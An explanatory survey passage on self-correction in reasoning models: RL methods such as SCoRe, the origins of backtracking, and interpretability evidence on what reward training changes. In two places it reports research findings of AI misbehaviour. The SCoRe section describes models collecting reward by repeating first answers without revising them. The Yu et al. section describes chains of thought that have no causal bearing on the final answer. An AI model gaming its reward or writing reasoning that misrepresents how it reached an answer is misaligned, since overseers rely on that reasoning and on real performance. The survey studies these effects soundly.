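4. Producing a different continuation. On its second attempt, the model replaces 8 with its own remainder, 1, and gets 24, which correctly leaves 3.

The word "Wait" marks only an interruption in the text, which is roughly the start of the third step. A model can write it without having detected an error, then go back to the wrong line or repeat the same calculation. That would help explain why forcing "Wait" by rule lowered accuracy. A model can also take all four steps without any such word, by dropping one approach and trying another.

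A model that looks again also has to leave correct work alone. Suppose a share $a$ of its first answers are right, and on a second look it repairs a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)f - as$$

If a model's first answers are right 90% of the time, self-correction raises accuracy only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. Detecting which answers are wrong therefore matters more as first answers improve.

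### Before reasoning models, a second look often did harm

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked chat models to answer a question, review the answer, and use the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. None of the three wordings of the review request tried on GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy on GSM8K.

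Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 then rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and reached 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Using the key this way shows which answers are wrong and prevents the model from revising correct ones. Even random guessing would raise multiple-choice scores under that rule. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning", which places the weakness in the first step, detecting errors.

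Reviewing an answer is also worthwhile only if it improves accuracy more than spending the same computation on new attempts. In one test, three copies of a model debated an answer over two rounds and scored 83.0%. A majority vote over as many answers as the debate produced, each generated independently, scored 88.2%.

A year later, Kumar's group at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train self-correction directly, with a method called SCoRe. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each MATH-500 problem. For the second attempt, they told it only that there might be an error.

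| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, and learning to fix those did not make the trained model better at fixing its own new ones. Models also tended to learn to make almost no changes to their first answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts had the same result, because a model can get as much reward on the training problems by perfecting its first answer and repeating it as by improving between attempts.

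SCoRe makes the second strategy less attractive. The first stage rewards the second answer while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two answers. If right answers earned 1, wrong answers earned 0, and α were 2, the second answer's reward including the bonus would be 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right one, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

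Before SCoRe training, the model's second attempt lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 11.2 points. After training, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. So for mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave its answer alone. On a set of programming problems, corrections accounted for most of the improvement, rising from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems.

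Kumar and colleagues also tried rewarding a single attempt, which is closer to RLVR. Accuracy on first answers rose to 61.8%, but it still fell by 2.4 points when the model revised them, so rewarding correct answers did not by itself teach this model to revise usefully. With a long chain of thought, however, a model can fix a mistake before it gives its final answer. The checker grades only that answer, so the mistake doesn't lower the reward. A reasoning model could therefore learn to correct itself within one attempt without a special bonus, and DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero had done so.

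### The "aha moment"

In DeepSeek's example, R1-Zero interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), however, describes a replication by Xie and colleagues in which a model learned complex self-correction without talking to itself in this way.

Whether self-correction emerged from reward training depends on what R1-Zero's starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, could already do. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran that model on 500 problems from the MATH training set and found that it already wrote passages of self-reflection. In a problem about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, it broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. Another example is weaker evidence of self-correction, because the model wrote "Aha!" when it noticed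 a trigonometric identity it could use, not when it found a mistake.

Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off the keyword list they used to count such passages because these phrases produced too many false positives. The stricter phrases still produced some. For example, one answer included the instruction to increase a number "and check again", which was a step in a search procedure, not reflection. The researchers therefore counted a passage only when both the keywords and a language model acting as judge identified it as reflection.

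Language-model judges can be badly wrong, especially about base models. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, had experts label 60 sentences from Olmo-3-7B before and after reward training, without knowing which were which. By the experts' labels, the rate of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language-model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's were close to the experts'. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge can mislabel a base model's rambling as self-correction. The individual passages from DeepSeek-V3-Base show that self-correction existed before reward training, but the counts are weaker evidence of how common it was.

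R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but reflection did not reliably accompany better answers. Liu's group took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison could hide a benefit, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly.

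The growing length of R1-Zero's answers is also ambiguous. Its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters and its wrong ones 8,206, compared with 621 and 1,039 for the base model. Liu and colleagues trace part of such growth to a flaw in GRPO, which divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens receives an eighth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training can lengthen wrong answers even if the extra text is useless.

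### Where the habit comes from

If reward can strengthen only what a model already does, models that start with different behaviors should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with Countdown, the number puzzle used in *Stream of Search*. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with the same rewards. Both scored low at first, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

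The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' text: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into parts) and backward chaining (working back from the target). The untrained Qwen model showed more of all four than Llama did. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely backtracked.

To teach Llama the missing behaviours, they then fine-tuned it, before reward training, on Countdown solutions that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display them. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under the same rewards, or more. Solutions that displayed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Filling the examples with placeholder text of the same length did not help, and Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. So the benefit came from the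 procedure in the examples, not from correct answers or extra length.

Llama also matched Qwen after continued pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected to contain more of the four behaviours. This strongly supports the re-weighting view of self-correction, because ordinary-looking text supplied the behaviour and reward made it effective. It doesn't rule out Llama discovering backtracking from reward alone, since the run was short and used only four attempts per question, which gave a rare behaviour little chance to appear and be rewarded.

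Kou and colleagues found a similar pattern for the word "wait". They examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. The other reflective openings that Kou's group tracked, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take its place.

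The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about once in 3,400, mostly to correct itself. Reward could have turned a very rare habit into a regular one. But Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data, so Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in the base model.

In Olmo-3-7B, the word was almost absent after the main part of pretraining. It appeared about 4 times per 1,000 tokens after the next stage, whose data included reasoning texts. Reward training then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13.

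Reward can also remove the habit. Kou's group fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word never appeared in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A run with a much higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure to be brief doesn't explain the word's disappearance. Gandhi's primed Llama, by contrast, kept its backtracking and verification through training, though in some runs it lost the other two behaviours. Backtracking helps in Countdown, which can hardly be solved without trying several combinations, whereas a habit of opening sentences with "Wait" may bring no extra reward.

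These results don't show how much the models without "wait" were correcting themselves silently. Late in training, Gandhi's Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of reflective words would have shown a decline in checking.

### What reward training changes

Kou and colleagues tested error detection directly by giving Olmo-3-7B either the correct opening steps of a solution or a copy with one arithmetic error inserted. They recorded whether the model wrote "Wait" within the next two sentences. Before reward training, it did so after 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. After training, these figures rose to 73.7% and 25.4%.

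A model that merely hesitated more would raise both figures together. Signal detection theory separates hesitation from discrimination with the measure

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is zero for a model that cannot tell errors from correct steps. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so reward training improved detection as well as making the model readier to interrupt itself.

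The model's interruptions remained an unreliable sign of error. If one opening in ten contained an error, about 24% of the trained model's interruptions would follow an error, compared with 21% before training. The model could already detect some errors before any reward training, so training improved an existing ability, at least in its outward behaviour. In versions of Olmo first fine-tuned on reasoning texts, reward training barely changed the interruptions. Measurements inside the network are needed to tell whether better detection involves a new computation.

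Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, studied how the amount of self-correction changes in harder calculations. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that already corrected itself. They trained it with rewards on physics problems with checkable answers, then counted explicit reversals such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 8,000 attempts per model.

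| Reversals per attempt | Before | After reward training | After imitating a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

Woodward and colleagues conclude that reward training barely changed the total amount of backtracking but shifted it towards problems the model could solve. Some of that shift would occur even if the model backtracked exactly as before. Training raised accuracy from about 39% to 54%, so many attempts that would once have failed now count as correct, and failed attempts contained more reversals to begin with. If the newly correct attempts contained as many reversals as the average earlier failure, this alone would raise the average for correct attempts from 12.9 to about 18, roughly two-thirds of the observed increase. Comparing correct attempts at the same problem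 before and after training would show how much of the rest is a real change in behaviour.

The model that learned by imitation backtracked much less than the reward-trained model. It scored higher on problems like those in training (58% to 54%) but lower on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers. A model can backtrack less and still answer better, since one that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct. In failed attempts on the 20 problems where reward training helped most, factual errors such as misremembered physics fell more than any other kind, from 0.59 to 0.37 per attempt. Mathematical errors stayed about as frequent.

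Much apparent self-correction never changes the answer. Kou and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2025) as finding that reflection after a model has reached an answer mostly confirms it, and another study as finding that suppressing reflective words does little harm to reward-trained models' performance. Confirmation can still be useful, since if a model's first answers are right 90% of the time, a perfect check would confirm 90% of them. But if reflection mostly confirms answers, the length of a reflective passage is a poor measure of how many errors the model has corrected.

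The written reasoning may even have no effect on the answer at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short and measured how likely the model then was to give the answer it had given after the full chain. If $p_k$ is that probability after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, their measure of causal importance is

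$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model was already as committed to its answer before the reasoning as after it. Any "correction" in such a chain corrects nothing.

They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards for correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Some of these puzzles may not need written reasoning. On puzzles where the chains after training scored low on both causal importance and how well an outside model could recover the answer from them, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. On puzzles where the chains scored high on at least one of these measures, training with reasoning gave a lead of about 18 points. Causal importance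 rose on Countdown, which fits the idea that backtracking matters in that game.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to fix the problem. On eight puzzles where causal importance had fallen almost to zero, fine-tuning the model on 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before reward training raised causal importance after that training from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding causal importance to the reward also worked, without any examples. Rewarding answers alone can make a model more accurate while its answers depend less on the reasoning it writes, so accuracy gains after RLVR aren't by themselves evidence of better self-correction.

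### A theorem about learning to turn back

The experiments suggest that models learn backtracking from text that shows it, or from their own failed attempts. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a version of this for a simple mathematical model in which reasoning is a walk on a graph.

The walk starts at a source and reaches a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a row of $K$ "diamonds", which are pairs of nodes joined by $L$ parallel edges. Every branch ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. The model chooses each move based only on its current edge and direction of travel. It has no information about which branch is right, so it has to try them and return to the fork after each failure. During pretraining it learns the graph, and afterward it chooses among all legal moves with equal probability.

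Wei and Kim first fine-tune this model on shortest paths from the source to a leaf, which are like worked solutions with no false starts. Forward moves become nearly certain. But a shortest path contains no backward moves, so their probabilities don't change from pretraining.

Suppose each diamond has five edges and the model has just reached a wrong leaf. When it backtracks to a diamond, it has six legal moves. Five lead back across the diamond and one returns towards the leaf, so it continues backwards with probability 5/6. On the other side, only one of the six moves continues towards the fork, while the other five go forward across the diamond again. The chance of getting past a diamond is therefore 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If the model moves forward even once, its training makes it continue all the way to the leaf, and it has to start again. It gets out on about one try in 373 with three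 diamonds, and about one in seven trillion with 15.

Reward training fixes this because it uses the model's own walks, which go into dead ends, so it also updates the backward moves. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step. Every walk continues until it reaches the target and earns the 1, so the model learns to retreat efficiently because of the penalty. At first, the updates for some backward moves in the middle of a branch can discourage retreat, because a model facing backwards there may have turned round by accident on the correct branch. Once forward moves become reliable, these accidents stop and the updates favour retreat everywhere.

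Wei and Kim prove that the reward-trained model then needs a number of steps proportional to $WK$, while the imitator needs on the order of $WL^K$ steps, which grows exponentially with the depth of the branches. In their simulation, with 15 branches of 15 diamonds and five edges in each, the reward-trained model took about 900 steps on average.

The theorem is more about the contents of the training data than about reinforcement learning. When Wei and Kim fine-tune the pretrained model on the reward-trained model's walks, including the failed branches, it becomes just as efficient. An outside program that stops the imitator from using the same edge twice in the same direction also removes the exponential scaling, though a factor of $L$ remains. Both sides of the debate can cite this result. Each backward move was possible before reward training, which fits the re-weighting view, but a complete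 retreat was so improbable that, in practice, the model could make one only after training.

The theorem covers only the third step of self-correction, returning. Detecting an error is trivial on this graph because the only legal move from a wrong leaf is back, whereas a mistaken line of algebra can continue for pages. The length penalty also matters. R1-Zero had none, but Wei and Kim expect a fixed length limit to have a similar effect.

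### Recovering from errors in longer tasks

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by using tools over many steps, can learn of a mistake from a failed test or an error message. But the mistake may be harder to correct than one in reasoning. A model can simply abandon a line of reasoning, while an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message may be unable to undo it.

Kumar and colleagues cite Olausson and colleagues (2023) as finding that strong models failed to repair their programs even with partial feedback such as test cases. A model can also be good at repairing another model's errors without being good at repairing its own. In Kumar's tests, a model trained to imitate pairs of wrong and right programs repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, nearly as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. When it revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose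 from 52.4% to 64.6%.

None of these experiments measures recovery from errors in a task that takes hours. Kou's reward-trained models had at most 32 billion parameters and learned from mathematics problems in English, Woodward's problems are single calculations, and Yu's are mostly puzzles. Higher success rates on long tasks don't show that an agent has become better at repairing errors, because it may only be making fewer of them. Researchers could measure repair separately by inserting the same error partway through a task and comparing how often the model recovers before and after reward training, as Kou did for arithmetic.

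## Inside the network: reused circuits or new ones?

After reward training, Olmo-3-7B was better at telling faulty openings from correct ones. We can't tell from its text whether it learned a new way to detect errors or made better use of an old one. To find out, researchers examine the numbers a network computes before it predicts a token, and the weights that produce them.

### Circuits, directions and steering

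A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which transforms each token's list separately.

A circuit is a set of these parts and their connections that explains a particular behaviour. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) check a circuit by disabling the connections outside it and seeing whether the model still performs the task.

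A list of activations is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. One way to find such a direction is to subtract averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ where the behaviour occurs}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ overall})$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer. If the activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) just before the model backtracked and (1, 1) overall, the direction would be (2, 0).

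The direction might accompany backtracking without causing it, so researchers test it by steering. While the model writes, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model then backtracks more often, and adding a random direction of the same length does not have that effect, the direction can cause backtracking.

### Steering a base model with the trained model's timing

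Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to try to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They worked in three stages:

1. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a network that describes each sentence using a few features from a short list, here 5 to 15. Another language model named the features from example sentences.
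2. For each feature, they trained a steering vector in the base model. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's text, found the places where the two would choose different next tokens, and adjusted the vector to make the reasoning model's choice more likely.
3. They combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the answer. Where the models disagree about the next token, the autoencoder identifies the strongest feature in the reasoning model, and a program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

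They tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project, had learned from rewards alone, and four had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had done both. These are some of the results:

| Reasoning model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | MATH-500 | 39% | 55% | 59% | 83% |
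| ORZ-32B | GSM8K | 70% | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| ORZ-32B | MATH-500 | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | GSM8K | 69% | 78% | 98% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-32B | MATH-500 | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |

Across three tests, the hybrids recovered on average 76% of the gap for the reward-trained models, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, the average was about 8%. (The abstract gives 11%, which matches the results if QwQ-32B is included.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has, whereas imitation can add new ones.

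Control experiments show that the vectors themselves matter. In two of the reward-trained pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the feature at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

The 76% average overstates how well the method explains the stronger models. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ models, the hybrids recovered only about half the gap on the two sets of MATH problems. Some of that recovery may have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly below the 7-billion one on both GSM8K and MATH-500, which suggests that the test conditions lowered its scores.

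The unexplained half could come from new mechanisms, or the vectors could be imperfectly fitted. Imperfect fitting has a precedent in image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that vectors fitted to imitate a reward-trained model reproduced only part of its gain, but vectors trained directly on the reward exceeded that gain.

The hybrid also gets a lot of help from the reasoning model. It runs that model at every step, as does the token replacement tested by Zhang and colleagues, and Venhoff's vectors were trained to predict the reasoning model's tokens. A vector labelled "verification" may therefore do something other than start a check.

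Another group, working without a reasoning model, froze a model's weights and used rewards to train only a steering vector for each layer, which they added at every token. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that this matched full reward training on standard mathematics benchmarks. Because each vector is the same at every token, it can't determine when to check or backtrack, so the frozen model must supply the timing too. This result fits the re-weighting view even better than Venhoff's account does.

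Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, then trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed over half the gap to full training, mostly by making the model begin its answers with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's gain. A vector one layer earlier did better and also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", possibly discouraging the model from finishing too soon. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap.

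### An old representation with a new use

A representation can exist in the base model without producing the behaviour it later controls. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found an example in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran both models over the same chains of thought and collected activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Subtracting the average activations gave one direction for each model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

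Adding either direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not directly favour the word "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract, which the distilled model had learned to use as a cue for backtracking.

Ward and colleagues present this as an existence proof, not a full explanation. The direction was active in much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The distilled model had also learned by imitation. Venhoff's group tested the same pair of models, and their hybrid recovered almost none of the gap between the two. Both results suggest that imitation gave the distilled model connections its base model lacked, but they don't show that rewards would have done the same.

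Whether such a connection counts as re-weighting depends on what "new" means. A circuit includes connections as well as parts, so linking an old representation to a new behaviour creates a new circuit. The output, though, is new only if the base model could not have written the same text in a practical number of attempts. Some base models do occasionally backtrack, so backtracking may not be new in this second sense.

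Connections also vary in strength and are seldom exactly zero, just as almost no text has zero probability. To claim that a connection is absent, we therefore need to state a limit, as we do with pass@k. One reasonable limit is the strongest steering under which the model still writes coherently. If the base model shows no trace of the behaviour up to that limit, it makes sense to call the connection a new mechanism built from old parts. If ordinary steering produces the behaviour, as it seems to for many of the ORZ models' gains, re-weighting is the better description.

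### Which attention heads training changes

Researchers can also compare circuits before and after training. Park and colleagues did this every 100 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, looking for attention heads that were in the trained model's circuit but not the original's. Fine-tuning on worked solutions added many such heads, most of which stayed. GRPO added only a few, which appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly improves the use of existing pathways.

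A head that is new to the circuit can already have affected the model's answers before training. When Park's group halved the output of some of these GRPO heads in the original model, accuracy on MATH rose from 56% to 63%, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%. The AIME drop is only from four solved problems to one, but neither score should have changed if the heads had done nothing before training. The circuit comparison also used different text for each model, so some differences between the circuits may come from the text.

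In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked why reward training tends to preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning on given answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained that model further with a variant of GRPO. To find each model's circuit, they searched for a small set of attention heads that could change the model's answer when given activations from an altered question.

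The original model's circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. About 52% of these were still in the circuit after fine-tuning, and 68% were in the reward-trained model's circuit. Some overlap is expected by chance, because each circuit includes about half of all heads. A random circuit the size of the fine-tuned model's would contain 46% of the original heads, and one the size of the reward-trained model's would contain 51%. The reward-trained circuit therefore overlaps with the original clearly more than chance would predict, and the fine-tuned circuit only slightly more.

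The reward-trained model started from the fine-tuned one, yet its circuit was more similar to the original model's. Reward training must therefore have restored some of the original heads, unless the search itself is unreliable. Repeating the search on the same model would show how much its results vary. The study also covers only one model and leaves out the MLPs. Still, it gives a reason not to treat change in output as a measure of internal change, because the reward-trained model's output probabilities had moved further from the original's than the fine-tuned model's had, despite its more similar circuit.

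### Tracing concepts through training on tic-tac-toe

Researchers can list every position in tic-tac-toe and calculate the best move, whereas it is hard to list every concept a model might need for mathematics. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO to play the game and examined their activations during training. The trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup. The original models did so in at most 8% when forced to use the same answer format, so learning the format doesn't explain the improvement.

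Nagar and Tan tested for each concept with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, the score was 1.000 both before and after training. The score for the strategic situation, such as having to block, fell only slightly, from 0.861 to 0.856, and the score for the board's symmetry class fell from 0.686 to 0.684.

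Training changed how prominent the concepts were in the middle layers, making the stage of the game a much stronger organising feature and whose turn it was a much weaker one. Nagar and Tan conclude that reward training neither added nor removed information about these concepts, and that the models improved by relying more on what was already explicit in the prompt.

They also tested where in the network the model chooses its move. They took pairs of boards with different best moves and copied the activations at the answer position from one run to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's choice to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. Activations from an unrelated board did so in only 12. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect, so the model did not make its final choice in the reorganised middle layers.

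This is good evidence against new strategic concepts appearing before the model starts writing, but weaker evidence against new computation. Whose turn it is and how many moves have been played do not determine the best move, so a model that improves from 8% to 76% must be using the contents of the squares more effectively. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, so they would miss computation in the chain of thought. The study also covers only one game, models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and concepts that Nagar and Tan mostly chose in advance.

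### How many weights change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, meaning they moved by no more than 0.00001. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

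In two experiments, researchers repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first run and did at least as well on average. Runs with different random seeds also overlapped by about 60% in which weights they changed, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Reinforcement learning seems to change few of a model's weights mainly because the model learns from its own attempts, which it already finds likely, rather than because of the rewards. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, also left about 91% of its weights unchanged.

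Most of these weights did receive updates, but rounding erased them. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. As *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains, this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured single updates to a 30-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, about 0.6% of the 16-bit weights changed, compared with 99.5% of the more precise copies that the training program keeps.

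*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count with a test suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reward training. The two lowest figures, 38% and 36%, are for the ProRL models, which were trained for unusually long, more than 3,000 steps. In DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, 54% of weights were unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share of changed weights grows as training continues, so the small share of changed weights partly reflects short training.

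Zhu and colleagues argue that which weights change is more informative than how many. Reward training tends not to change the weights that contribute most to a layer's dominant patterns, while supervised fine-tuning tends to change them. Five reward-training runs from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. This suggests that the structure left by pretraining guides which weights reward training changes.

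### Training only 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small an update could be and still improve reasoning. Each weight matrix $W$ can be factored into $U\Sigma V^\top$, which separates its strongest patterns from its weaker ones. Their method keeps only the strongest patterns in these factors and changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

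where the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices and only the numbers $v_i$ are trained. Many layers share the same $v_i$, so 13 numbers can adjust the whole network.

GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. For this test, they are surely right that the model already had the method, because 26 bytes are far too few to hold a new one for solving word problems.

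The size of that gain is less certain. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, which would leave a gain of only 3.6 points. Tests that include harder problems give a better idea of what a tiny update can do. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of full gain | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Share of full gain |
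|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | – | 37.2% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% | not reported | – |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% | 43.7% | 29% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 95% | 52.8% | 70% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% | 55.0% | 80% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% | 59.5% | 100% |

The instruction-tuned model needs only a tiny update, but the mathematics model gains more from full training, and an update of 100,000 numbers doesn't match that gain. On AIME 2024, it reached 30% with that update and 40% with full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. Tiny updates therefore produce most of the gain when the gain is modest and the model is well prepared. A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information, so a short run may provide only enough for a small update.

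### Does a small change rule out a new ability?

A small change in a network's weights can cause a large change in what it computes. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that switches on when their sum exceeds a threshold of 0.5 computes "or". Raising the threshold to 1.5 makes it compute "and". Large changes can also have no effect. Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices in a way that altered individual weights throughout them but left the model's output the same.

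Percentages can also make a change sound smaller than it is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed is about 94 billion, more than the total in any model used in the steering experiments.

Experiments that train only a few numbers are better evidence for re-weighting than counts of changed weights, because they limit how much training could have added. They rule out training as the source of the underlying skills. But those few numbers can still combine existing skills into a procedure the model had never carried out, as a few lines of code can call a large library.

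None of this evidence comes from the most heavily trained models. The steering studies stop at 32 billion parameters, and the circuit and concept studies used smaller models. Hu and colleagues measured models of up to 671 billion parameters, but they counted the weights changed by each update, not the total changed over a long run. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the share of weights left unchanged could shrink with much more training. They also acknowledge that even R1-Zero might be undertrained, though they think this unlikely. The leading laboratories now use far more reinforcement learning than went into these open models. They do not release their best models' weights from before and after this training, so outside researchers cannot check whether those models still depend on circuits from pretraining.

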